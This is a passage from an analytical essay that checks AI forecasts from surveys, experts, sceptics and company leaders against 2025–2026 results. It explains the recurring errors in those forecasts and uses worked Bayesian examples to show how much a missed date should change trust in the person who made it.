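| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

They were almost exactly right on two of the five benchmarks, and SWE-bench was the only one they overestimated. Their largest benchmark miss was Cybench, which they underestimated by 20 points. Some respondents seem to have thought that companies would be reluctant to publish high scores for hacking.

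The revenue forecast is the most surprising error because the respondents were among the most bullish people in the world. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure for OpenAI that was four months old. From the correct baseline of about $6.4 billion, the tripling that the more optimistic respondents expected would have brought revenue to $19.2 billion, but it grew almost fivefold.

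They were less sure whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks from its models. The survey's median answers were 60% for hacking, 65% for models acting on their own and 30% for biological and similar weapons, and OpenAI raised all three. Those medians have an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% every time.

Epoch AI also compared respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 with those who expected them later. The people with shorter timelines made higher benchmark forecasts, but the two groups were about equally accurate, with the later group ahead by a margin too small to be meaningful. Most of the later group still expected such machines by 2040, so the result doesn't show that optimists and sceptics were equally accurate. It does show that a person can forecast next year's benchmarks well without being right about AGI. Eli Lifland of *AI 2027*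 and Ege Erdil, who expects AGI to take decades, disagree mainly about how much the benchmarks mean.

### Forecasts for the end of 2026

A larger panel has been forecasting AI's progress since the summer of 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports forecasts from 339 experts, including leading computer scientists, economists and staff of AI companies, as well as from superforecasters and members of the public. The typical expert expected much slower progress than the heads of the AI companies did, and superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts or expected slightly less progress.

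Todd, who joined the panel that August, compared its forecasts with events in October 2026.

| Measure | Forecast | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 75% by 2030 (median expert); 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard programming problems | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd, well above average) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most); 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
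| Share of US work done with AI's help | 4% by end of 2025 (most) | 5.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The FrontierMath result is especially awkward for the panel. The AI Digest's respondents had forecast a score of 40% for the end of 2025. Todd answered about eight months later, with more evidence, and still expected only 32% by the end of 2026. He says he often split the difference between the slow trend of earlier years and the faster one that began in 2024, and the faster one continued. He also misjudged how scores grow. On a logarithmic trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, so he should have expected the percentage-point gains to get much larger.

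The programming result is based on very few problems. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected a score of 14% on the benchmark's hard problems in 2026 and 33% by 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025. But a reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. Earlier models had solved three between them and GPT-5.2 solved five, so the median forecast for 2026 was about three problems too low.

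Todd's comparison also puts the cautious forecasters at a disadvantage because he made it in October, when a forecast for the end of December could already have proved too low but not yet too high. Revenue had passed the superforecasters' $90 billion forecast in July, while Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for all the leading companies was still unresolved, and he suspected it was too optimistic. A fair comparison has to wait until January, but it will probably still favour the people who expected more, because the cautious forecasts for mathematics and programming were so far below the results.

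Company leaders did best in the comparison, since their forecasts were only slightly too early. Todd's rule of thumb is that when they say six months, it means six to 18. Dario Amodei's forecast about code just about fits that rule if it refers only to Anthropic's own programmers, but Musk's forecasts of AI smarter than any person do not. Even *AI 2027* was too low on revenue. It projected $38 billion of annualized revenue for the largest AI company in September 2026, and Anthropic had about $65 billion.

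The cautious forecasters were right about AI's effect on the wider world. Todd and most of the others expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and there has been none.

The panel has noticed its errors. In a survey from April to May 2026, it repeated a question from the previous summer about how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the average rose by 0.20 among experts and by 0.39 among superforecasters, who had started lower. The typical panelist still expected AGI in about 2050, a forecast that can't be checked yet.

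Some of the panel's original views already look outdated. Murphy and colleagues found that the average expert gave a 28% chance to a "slow" scenario in which AI in 2030 would be little better than in 2025. The panel will vote in 2030 on which scenario occurred, but the slow one seems hard to justify after AI's mathematical results this autumn.

### A correction ten months early

Ajeya Cotra came third among the AI Digest's 421 forecasters and now works at METR, so she should be about as good at forecasting AI progress as anyone. In January 2026 she forecast the longest time horizon that METR would measure at a 50% success rate by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, and she gave an 80% chance that the horizon would exceed 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would exceed 40. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours.

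By March, Cotra no longer believed her earlier forecast. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explained that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a measured time horizon of about 12 hours. The model solved 14 of the 19 tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours, at least some of the time. Her new guess was that the time horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

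Cotra was right to raise her forecast, but perhaps not by that much. At the four-month doubling time that Daniel Kokotajlo used that spring, a time horizon of 12 hours in February would grow to about 68 hours by December, well above 24 hours and also above her 80th percentile. But the measurements are rough. METR's range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model had solved nearly all the tasks, leaving very few that were hard enough to show its limits. Cotra doubted that her colleagues could build new tasks quickly enough to measure the horizon through the rest of the year. If they can't, it will never be possible to check her January forecast properly, though she has already judged it herself.

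She also pointed out that a horizon of several weeks may not mean much. A one-hour task is hard to divide between people, but a month-long project usually consists of shorter pieces. An AI that reliably does two-week tasks might manage much longer projects by giving the pieces to copies of itself, although she thought this would probably not work completely. Someone who expects slow progress because projects are long could be wrong for this reason.

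### Mathematics

No forecast by a large group of researchers has been as wrong as the one about famous mathematical problems. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences estimated when AI would solve an unsolved problem of the kind that has a Millennium Prize. Todd reports that their median estimate was about 2054. OpenAI published its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations in September 2026, 21 months after the survey, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

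The experts on the forecasting panel did better but still expected much slower progress than occurred. According to Murphy and colleagues, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of these problems, or give substantial help in solving one, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance below 30%. A 60% forecast that comes true earns a respectable Brier score of 0.16, but that score doesn't reflect how long the experts expected to wait. If the chance is the same every year for 15 years, 60% overall means about 6% a year, and the proof came in roughly the first year. Todd had given a 7% chance of a solution by December 2027.

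Todd thinks he went wrong by expecting a wide gap between solving FrontierMath problems, whose answers are already known, and having a new idea. The gap turned out to be narrow. Many sceptics made the same assumption, which was reasonable in 2024 because no AI had yet solved a famous open problem.

Eric Schmidt was one of the few who expected the breakthrough. He predicted world-class AI mathematicians within a year. Todd dates this forecast to July 2025 and notes that Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". By that date, Schmidt's year ended in July 2026, so he missed by at most two months if the Navier–Stokes proof is the test. He was much closer than Marcus or the 1,000 researchers.

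A bet on AI's own forecasting skill went the same way. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* recounts a 2025 podcast in which the statistician Nate Silver predicted that AI would take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, and the economist Tyler Cowen predicted one or two. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a probable tie. Results on December 1 from a Metaculus contest were a little less clear. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that a team of ten professional forecasters beat the ten best AI systems by a margin far too small to be significant, but four of the professionals individually beat every AI system. Cowen's forecast is therefore at least partly met, and Silver will be right only if the remaining gap lasts another decade.

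Delay ratios make these errors comparable with those of the optimists.

| Forecast | Time allowed | Time taken | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 researchers: theorems fit for a top mathematics journal | 50 years | At most 10 years | 0.2 or less |
| 2022 researchers: the same | 15 years | At most 4 years | 0.27 or less |
| 2024 researchers: a problem like the Millennium Prize ones | About 29 years | 21 months | 0.06 |
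| 2025 panel of experts: 75% on FrontierMath | About 5 years | At most 13 months | 0.2 or less |
| Silver: AI matches the best human forecasters | 10–15 years | About 9 months, if a tie counts | 0.05–0.08 |

A ratio of 0.06 means that the researchers allowed about 17 times as long as was needed. Claude took two to three times as long as Amodei predicted to write 90% of Anthropic's code, and Aidan McLaughlin's Millennium Prize forecast took 1.5 to 1.7 times as long as he predicted to come true. By this measure the optimists' errors were much smaller. The comparison favours them somewhat, because the table leaves out slow forecasts about AGI that have not been proved wrong, and because Musk's ratios are still growing. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, because a computer can check a proof without an experiment.

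### Gary Marcus's bets

Marcus is the best-known critic of fast forecasts, and his record is better than the line about fantasy suggests. He was right to doubt that AI would surpass every person by the end of 2025, and right that no system would manage more than four of the tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage by then. The second forecast was fairly safe, because the bet itself runs to the end of 2027 and is still open.

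His oldest bet is also still open, at least in principle. In 2022, after Musk said that he would be surprised not to have AGI by 2029, Marcus drew up five tests with the computer scientist Ernest Davis and said that AI would have to pass at least three. Wadhwa and Marcus listed them:

- follow a film and explain the characters, their conflicts and their motives;
- answer questions about a novel in a way that goes beyond the literal text;
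- work as a competent cook in any kitchen;
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, without simply joining up existing libraries;
- turn any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

Marcus offered to bet Musk $100,000, and people who agreed with Marcus raised the pool to $500,000. Musk never replied, so there is no bet. The tests are still useful because they are far more specific than anything Musk has said about 2029.

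More than halfway to the deadline, AI is closest to passing the mathematical test. OpenAI has produced a formal version of the Navier–Stokes proof, which is much harder than most proofs in the literature, though "any proof" is a high bar. On code, Cotra mentions agents that have written a web browser and a C compiler (a program that translates code into a form a machine can run), which would take a person weeks or months. She adds that they did not do it perfectly, and Marcus's test requires reliably bug-free code. The tests on films and novels need judges, and Marcus and Musk never appointed any. No robot is close to passing the cooking test. AI could plausibly pass the other tests needed to reach three by 2029, in which case Marcus would lose the bet he proposed.

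In 2022 Marcus and Wadhwa described the AI of the day as good for "surrealistic but entertaining conversations". That was fair, but ChatGPT came out six months later. Marcus has mostly been right when he denied that AI would do everything by a given date, but badly wrong when he ruled out a particular skill.

### Rodney Brooks's scorecards

On January 1, 2018, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and sceptic of fast AI progress, published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots and AI, and space travel, and promised to grade them every year until 2050. In most of them, he predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a given year. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, concluded that his predictions had held up pretty well and that he had been "a little too optimistic".

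That verdict is fair for robots and driverless cars. In 2018 Brooks predicted that no lab would demonstrate a robot that could find its way around almost any American home before 2026, or one that could carry a parcel from a van into a house before 2025. By January 2026 he knew of no demonstration of either. He also wrote that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. Waymo, the leading service, was in five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026. Brooks was clearly a better forecaster than Musk, who said in 2015 that truly self-driving cars were two years away.

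His record on language models is more mixed. He predicted that between 2023 and 2027 people would agree on the "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning, and that somebody had already published the key paper. He gives himself credit for ChatGPT, since the main idea behind it appeared in 2017. His timing was good, though he admits he had no idea it would be language models. But language models are a form of deep learning, so the prediction, read literally, was only partly met. By his own account, he was too optimistic in forecasting a talking assistant with a long memory. He argued in January that language models still lacked the memory for it.

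"No earlier than" predictions are easy to get right in slow fields. A person who says that robots will not care for the elderly before 2028 is right whether they start in 2029 or never do. But a single early success refutes such a prediction, and the researchers who expected a Millennium-type proof in 2054 would have been badly wrong if they had said "no earlier than 2054." Brooks made most of his predictions about hardware, where early successes are rare.

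He also uses a category called "hemming and hawing" for things that look like what he said would take longer but do not match what their makers promised. He applies it to Waymo, whose staff can remotely tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light. This is a reasonable point about the technology, but it lets him decide after the fact what the promise was. He was stricter with himself on the 50-city prediction and agreed to count taxis that get such remote help, although in 2018 he had meant cars that needed none.

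In the summer of 2026, Brooks's *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* settled seven more predictions before their deadlines. He counted six as correct and admitted that the seventh, that space tourists would make suborbital flights more than once a week by 2026, had been too optimistic. He judged that robots could not be caring for the elderly or delivering parcels by 2028 because there had been almost no visible progress in eight years. He may well be right, but Cotra and Todd had recently seen years of expected progress in software happen within months, and he could have waited 18 months to be sure.

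Nineteen of his predictions remain. He has also added some for the decade to 2036, and one of them has a real chance of being wrong. He expects the dexterity of robots in practical use to remain "pathetic" next to human hands through 2036. Others will be nearly impossible to grade. For example, he thinks that no robot will seem "as intelligent, as attentive, and as faithful, as a dog" before 2048, but he hasn't said who would judge that.

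## Why do confident short-dated claims miss?

One version of Keenable's list of failed AI predictions keeps a single claim for each person. Of the 12 people on it whose claims date from 2016 to 2025, 11 expected too much of AI. Rodney Brooks was the only one who expected too little. He predicted that by 2020 the popular press would be reporting the end of the deep-learning era, but the boom was about to start.

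The compilers conclude that recent forecasters rarely got the direction wrong, as they would have by predicting a slowdown just before progress sped up. AI did advance, but forecasters were too confident, promised too much and expected it too soon. The prediction that AI would write 90% of Anthropic's code came true, but late. Geoffrey Hinton's forecast about radiologists was wrong about scope as well as timing, since software learned only part of a radiologist's work.

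Underestimates of AI are probably more common than lists of predictions suggest, because people who expect little from AI seldom name a date. In 2023 the commentator Brian Chau wrote that AI progress was slowing down or close to it, and that economic forecasts should assume abilities near those of the day (*2023 in AI predictions*). That was badly wrong, but the only date he gave was 2043, for a forecast about AGI, so no deadline has passed. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had said that, for all he knew, human-level AI might take thousands of years. He explains in *On being wrong about AI* that he thought he was being as uncertain as anyone could be. In practice he had asked for proof only from people who predicted dramatic change, not from those who predicted that things would stay much the same.

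### Words without a test

Changing the definition of the milestone can move an AI forecast by more years than a short-dated prediction covers. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, and the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116, according to RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. That 69-year gap is nearly as wide as the one in the 2016 survey. Even with a fixed definition, the framing of a survey question can shift the answer by ten to 15 years.

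Someone who predicts "AGI in two years" without defining AGI is hardly forecasting a date, because whether the forecast comes true depends on the definition. Sam Altman's forecast of AGI by January 2029 is still open under a strict definition, but it has already come true if Jensen Huang is right that AGI is here. Elon Musk's guess about the end of 2025 was wrong under a strict definition and a few months too early under Huang's. Leaving AGI undefined also makes it easy to be confident, because the speaker never has to list what would need to happen first.

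Vague claims also protect sceptics from being proved wrong. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini observed in *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024) that people would rather say AI can never reason, which nobody can refute, than say it will never beat a human at Go. Enthusiasts say AI will be as smart as people with PhDs, rather than that it will pass the PhD qualifying exam at Berkeley. Taylor thinks the term "AGI" becomes less useful over time, which makes sense because AI now meets some of the old definitions and fails others.

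The AI Futures Project shows that a forecaster can define a milestone more clearly. Lifland and colleagues forecast when AI will reach the Automated Coder milestone, the point at which a company would sooner give up its programmers than its AI tools. No company will face exactly that choice, so a scorer would have to ask managers, who might exaggerate. But the question would be definite, and forecasters who disagree about the date would at least be predicting the same event.

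### From most tasks to every task

A claim that AI will do everything comes true only when AI can do the hardest task. David Patterson was certain that AI would be capable of all jobs by the end of this month, but his prediction is about to fail because AI still can't do jobs like nursing and roofing. Dario Amodei suggested that AI might write essentially all code by March 2026, but that didn't happen even at Anthropic, where AI was writing most of the code.

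A simple model gives an idea of how long the remainder can take. Suppose there are 100 tasks, and each has the same small chance of falling to AI in any month, whatever happens to the others. Call the average wait for a task *T*. Half the tasks will be done after about 0.69*T*. The average wait for the last one is

*T* × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100) ≈ 5.2*T*,

which is about 7.5 times as long as it took to get halfway. If AI did half the tasks in four years, the full set would take about thirty. Real tasks do not fall independently, since a better general model improves many skills at once, and that shortens the wait. But tasks also differ in difficulty, and the ones that need a robot's hands are far harder for AI than essays, which lengthens it again. The RAND report makes the point without numbers: a system that beats people in 80% of fields could be very close to AGI or very far from it,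 depending on what is in the other 20%.

The effect shows up even within programming. Between March and September 2026, the odds that an agent had drafted a given pull request on GitHub roughly tripled. At that rate, the share drafted by agents would take a year to rise from 50% to 90%, and another 13 months to reach 99%. Amodei had allowed only six to nine months between "90 percent" and "essentially all".

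A prediction that AI will write "all" code can come true for a small enough group of programmers. Boris Cherny of Anthropic had stopped writing code by hand about four months before Amodei's deadline, so the bolder half of Amodei's prediction came true early for Cherny's own work.

### From a test score to finished work

People have forecast benchmark scores fairly well and AI's effects on work rather badly. Epoch AI cites the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's remark that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines expect, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines expect. Hinton's claim about radiologists went wrong in this way, and Altman's claim that agents would change what companies produce in 2025 partly did too. A model can score highly on a benchmark and still fail to produce finished work for several reasons.

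A benchmark score may overstate a model's skill. MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, was meant to be hard for years. GPT-3 scored about 43% on it in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, close to the experts' level of about 90%. But researchers also found that GPT-4 could guess missing answer options in MMLU 57% of the time, which suggests that it may have seen some of the questions in training. Companies can also submit a different model from the one they release. Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversational style on a popular leaderboard, and it differed substantially from the released model. Outside evaluators also often get lower scores than developers do, according to the RAND report that collects these cases.

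Another reason is that test tasks are tidier than real work, with clear instructions and a way to tell whether the answer is right. Epoch AI gives the example of RE-Bench, whose machine-learning problems have quick feedback and few things going on at once, while real AI research may involve millions of lines of code. Beating the human experts on RE-Bench, as Gemini 3 Pro did in 2025, does not show that a model can do their job.

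Reliability is another problem, because real projects have many steps. If a job has twenty steps and an AI gets each one right 95% of the time, it gets the whole job right only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). At 99% per step it succeeds 82% of the time, and to succeed nine times in ten it needs about 99.5%. Agents that notice and fix their own mistakes do better. They can often do this in programming, because a broken program usually fails when it runs, but there is no similar test for a badly judged clause in a contract.

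As long as the AI is unreliable, somebody has to check its work. Suppose it does a job correctly with probability *s*, and a person needs a fraction *r* of the job's usual time to check the result, then redoes the failures herself. On average, she spends *r* + (1 − *s*) of the usual time. If checking takes 30% of the usual time, she needs 80% of it in total when the AI succeeds half the time, and 50% when the AI succeeds 80% of the time. With a perfect AI she would still need 30%, unless she stopped checking. If checking takes 60% and the AI succeeds half the time, she needs 110%, so she would be quicker working alone.

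In a trial METR ran in early 2025, experienced open-source developers were 19% slower with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. METR's later work found a modest speedup, so the result is out of date as a measure of the tools. It is still a good reason to distrust forecasts based on how productive people feel. In an earlier experiment at Boston Consulting Group, GPT-4 helped consultants on tasks that suited it, but on tasks outside its range, those who used it did substantially worse than those who didn't.

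Adoption takes time even after the tool works. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but signing up is much easier than reorganising a hospital or a law firm around a new tool. Factories took decades to get measurable productivity gains from electricity. A study of the Danish labour market found hardly any effect of AI up to early 2024. People who expect fast change answer that a capable enough AI could help with its own adoption by learning how a company works and fixing whatever stands in the way. Nobody has been able to test this yet, and there is no sign of it in the data from ordinary software firms in early 2026, where agents produced more code but hardly more finished projects.

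Mathematics is the main exception, and it is also where sceptical forecasters did worst. A proof that a computer can check is finished work. Nobody has to install it in a company, and one correct proof in a thousand attempts is enough. This largely explains why Eric Schmidt's forecast of AI mathematicians held up while forecasts about office jobs did not. Revenue is another exception. In 2025 customers spent far more on AI than even the AI Digest's respondents had expected, whether or not they were finishing more work with it.

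### One impressive release

The claim that Manus would replace half of all office jobs within six months came after the agent suddenly became famous. Similarly, in the spring of 2023, around GPT-4's release, the LessWrong user "the gears to ascension" expected a burst of breakthroughs within three to 12 months because researchers now had a "weak AGI" to work with.

AI companies improve their models all year but release the improvements in batches. Someone who switches to a new model sees perhaps six months of progress in a day, and may expect the next gain to come just as quickly. She also tends to see the model's strengths first, in demonstrations its makers chose. Its weaknesses become clear over the following weeks, after the excited predictions have been published.

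The forecasts of large groups can swing too. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* describes how the average estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus fell from 50 years until AGI to five in the four years to the beginning of 2025. By February 2026, forecasters there had moved their dates two years later, to a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. That reversal is small beside the 45-year drop, so most of the drop looks like learning and only a little of it like overexcitement.

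Extrapolating from a new model is sometimes right. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, while the AI Digest's survey was open, and it raised the best score on FrontierMath from 2% to 24%. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 275 of the 413 respondents answered after the announcement. The median forecast for the best score at the end of 2025 was 40%, which was almost exactly right.

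The same survey shows where the method fails. After o3 raised the SWE-bench Verified score from 55% to about 72%, respondents overestimated further progress. Their median forecast was 88%, but all the models Epoch AI has run on the benchmark have together solved only 87% of its problems. Some respondents also forecast RE-Bench scores above 1.82, which is roughly the highest score the tasks allow. They had apparently extended the trend without considering the maximum possible score.

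### Ranges that are too narrow

A forecaster can allow for surprises by giving a range, but most people's ranges are too narrow. Amodei's range of three to six months for AI-written code missed by eight months or more, even at Anthropic. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2001 range for a self-improving AI ran from 2005 to 2020 and still ended too soon.

Carlini tested his readers on this in November 2024 by posting about 30 questions on the future of AI. For half the questions, readers gave the probability that something would happen. For the rest, they gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the answer. He promised to email people once a year until 2030 to remind them of their answers.

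He could find the problem before 2030 because the 90% ranges were so narrow that at most half of them could be right, whatever happened. Ranges that do not overlap cannot all contain the answer. Suppose ten readers forecast a score, each with 90% confidence, and five say 20% to 40% while the other five say 60% to 80%. Five are right if the score is 30% or 70%, none are right if it is 50%, and no score makes more than five right.

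Carlini's readers were volunteers, and some may have rushed through the questions. Professionals do better, but their ranges may also be too narrow. Murphy and colleagues found that about half the variance in their expert panel's forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and about half from disagreement among the experts. Spread is the square root of variance, so a typical expert's own spread was about 71% of the whole panel's, and she would have had to widen her range by about 40% to match it. An individual expert may have good reasons to trust her own view over her colleagues', but not every expert on the panel can.

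People give narrow ranges partly because they picture the steps going as planned and add time only for the delays they can think of. Listeners also encourage narrow ranges, since "this year or next" makes a better headline than "between one and thirty years".

The researchers who answered Katja Grace's 2016 survey are the best counterexample. Alexander compared their 90% ranges with what happened and found only one miss. They had been 90% sure that AI would beat people at the video game *Angry Birds* by 2023, and it had not. He was deeply impressed until he looked at the 2022 survey, whose respondents did much worse.

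### What the speaker gains

Musk was running an AI company when he predicted AI smarter than any person by the end of 2025, and Victor Taelin was predicting the success of his own firm. An early date can attract investors, staff and customers. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that shifting dates for AGI often reflect funding cycles, competition and the need to look like the leader. It also describes how ambiguity about the date is useful, since the claim that AGI is close supports calls for governments to invest quickly and regulate lightly, while the claim that it is still some way off can be repeated indefinitely.

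The evidence that motive causes the errors is thin, though the idea is plausible. Shane Legg has kept his forecast of 2028 since 2011, through many rounds of funding. Forum users with no company to promote missed their dates as badly as executives did. They may have wanted attention, but nearly everyone has that motive.

Sincere belief could produce the same pattern. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* points out that people are more likely to enter a field if they are optimistic about it. Someone who thinks AGI is five years away has a much stronger reason to start an AI company than someone who thinks it is fifty years away. The head of such a company would give early dates even with no investors to persuade.

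In a discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030*, one side argued that asking the car industry would be a reasonable start if you wanted to know how fast cars would be in five years. A critic replied that the industry would gain from exaggerating, and that he would rather ask its technicians off the record. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) did something close to this in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. They asked employees of AI companies, academic economists, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public for forecasts about AI and the American economy. When the dates in those forecasts pass, it should be possible to compare insiders with everyone else on the same questions, which interviews with executives do not allow.

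The argument in the company leaders' favour is that they know more. 80,000 Hours grants that they want to promote their work and raise money, but says that they see the next generation of systems first and have been "among the most right about recent progress". It gives no figures. Todd's October 2026 comparison does, and it found that company leaders' predictions were only slightly too early, while almost everyone else's were too late.

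Private information should help most with short-range forecasts. If a company head sees a model four months before the public does, and the length of task that AI can do doubles every four months, she has seen AI do tasks twice as long as any the public has seen it do. That is a large advantage in forecasting next year's benchmark scores. But four months is only 7% of a five-year forecast about AGI, and what she has seen doesn't help her judge whether the remaining problems are hard. So company leaders can be better than outsiders at forecasting benchmark scores without being better at forecasting AGI.

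Forecasters who predict early dates can also be accurate without inside information. The AI Futures Project does not sell an AI model, and its staff did well in the AI Digest's survey: Jonas Vollmer came 10th of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. The questions they did worst on were mostly ones where their forecasts were too high. Vollmer overestimated the SWE-bench Verified score, and the other two overestimated the RE-Bench score.

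Making a self-interested forecast can also help it come true. The chip industry adopted Gordon Moore's observation about the growing number of components on a chip as a schedule, and Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Predictions of early AGI have probably brought in some of the money now speeding up AI. If so, the self-interest that leads executives to name dates too soon also makes those dates somewhat less wrong.

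### Which claims people hear about

Bold claims spread further than cautious ones, whether or not they are better. People still repeat Marvin Minsky's forecast of human-level AI in three to eight years, although he denied making it. Readers remembered *AI 2027* for the year in its title, but its authors expected the milestones to come later.

AI Impacts lists several reasons why early dates reach the public more often than late ones. People worry more about what is near, so those who expect AI soon talk about it more, and publishers find them more interesting. Someone writing a book about 2050 will mention human-level AI if she expects it by then, and will probably leave it out if she doesn't. Record-keeping adds to the bias. Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and an early version of the database that Armstrong and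 Sotala used recorded Kurzweil's prediction but not Kapor's. Another group had apparently answered "within 70 years", "much later" or "never", and the same database kept only the people who said 70 years.

AI Impacts estimates that the effect shifts the median date by less than a decade. That matters little for a forecast about 2060, but it could be longer than the whole lead time of a short-horizon claim.

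Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 people hold dates for some AI milestone, spread evenly over the next 20 years, and it arrives in year ten. The group's average date is about right. But after five years, 25 of the dates have passed, and all 25 were wrong. Even a complete list of the dated claims would show a success rate of zero at that point, because only the earliest dates can be checked. The other 75 people were right that it would take more than five years, and counting them gives a success rate of 75%. But if four in five of the people with early dates state their views publicly and only one in five of the others do, the record holds 20 misses and 15 hits, a success rate of 43%.

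The commenter who complained about Taylor's 2023 collection made this objection, which is fair. But sceptics who give a date are hard to find. In a quick search, Taylor found no prediction by Andrew Ng or Yann LeCun, two prominent sceptics of early AGI, that AGI would not arrive by a specific year. The entries she did add included a claim that transformative AGI by 2043 was less than 1% likely.

A list made up mainly of bold claims leaves out many sceptics, so it understates how often they were right about AGI and hides how wrong they were about mathematics. A full record would include thousands of people who did not expect AGI by the end of 2025 and were right by any demanding definition. It would also include a great many people who were wrong by decades about the Millennium Prize problems, compared with a handful, like Aidan McLaughlin, who were wrong by months.

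Cautious forecasts sometimes make headlines too. Newspapers exaggerated how far Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast, and the AI Futures Project had to correct them. One explanation, from AI Impacts, is that people are most eager to state views they think others don't hold, which favours very late dates as well as very early ones. By then many readers knew Kokotajlo for predicting 2027, so a later date was surprising.

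Taylor's 2025 collection has many more cautious entries, including one from Ng, who thinks that AI able to do any intellectual task is "still decades away or longer". Taylor filed it under 2045, almost twenty years away. A few sceptics named nearer dates. In 2025, Daniel Jeffries predicted that one or two years later AI would still be unable to do every human job, and Taylor G. Lunt predicted that AI would not substantially speed up software projects by the end of 2027. Both predictions reach their dates next year, as do many of the boldest ones.

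## How much should a missed date count against the next claim?

A missed date should change both how much we trust the person who predicted it and when we expect the event to happen. It is easy to confuse the two and conclude that AGI must be far off because a company head was wrong about 2025. The worked examples use arithmetic to keep them separate. Their probabilities are invented to illustrate the method and do not measure any real forecaster.

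### Trust in the speaker

Suppose two kinds of people say something will happen "next year". Informative speakers know something, and their claims come true half the time. Uninformative speakers are guessing, and their claims come true 5% of the time, which is how often such things happen anyway. A listener who can't tell them apart starts with even odds that a speaker is informative.

If 1,000 speakers of each kind make one claim a year for five years, about 31 of the informative speakers will be wrong all five times (1,000 × 0.5⁵), and so will about 774 of the uninformative ones (1,000 × 0.95⁵). Of the 805 speakers with five straight misses, about 4% are informative, so the listener's trust should fall from 50% to about 4%. This way of revising a belief is called Bayes' rule.

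She can also work out how likely the sixth claim is to come true after five misses. Half of the 31 informative speakers will be right next time, as will 5% of the 774 others, which makes about 54 out of 805, or 7%. That is down from 27.5% for a first claim from an unknown speaker, and barely above the 5% she would have assumed without any claim.

The result depends heavily on the inputs.

| Informative speaker is right | Uninformative speaker is right | Trust at the start | Trust after one miss | Trust after five misses |
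|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 50% | 34% | 4% |
| 50% | 20% | 50% | 38% | 9% |
| 50% | 5% | 90% | 83% | 27% |
| 20% | 5% | 50% | 46% | 30% |
| 90% | 5% | 50% | 10% | About 0.001% |

The last two rows differ only in how often a good speaker should be right, which should depend on how sure the speaker sounds. Someone who says "there's a one in five chance" can miss five times and keep most of the listener's trust, while someone who says "for sure" loses nearly all of it after one miss.

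Scott Alexander works through a political example in Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*. A listener thinks there is practically no chance that a party will end democracy in its next term. Her friend says 90%, and she trusts the friend as much as herself, so she settles on 45%. If democracy survives three such terms, her estimate for the next one should fall to 0.09%. If the friend had said 2%, her confidence that the friend was right would have fallen only from 50% to 48.5% over the three terms.

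In the spring of 2024, Elon Musk twice gave the end of 2025 as his date. Both predictions failed on the same day for the same reason, so they are much closer to one miss than to two. A hit also counts for more than a miss. With the inputs in the first row, a hit multiplies the odds that a speaker is informative by ten, while a miss roughly halves them. A speaker with five misses and one hit would be back at a 29% chance of being informative.

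### What experts do after a miss

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist, spent almost 20 years collecting forecasts from experts on politics and economics for his book *Expert Political Judgment*. He asked each expert to rate how likely three possible outcomes were on a scale from 0 to 10, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position. According to Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, the experts were barely more accurate than giving every outcome a one-third chance. They did better than Berkeley undergraduates but worse than simple rules that extended the recent past.

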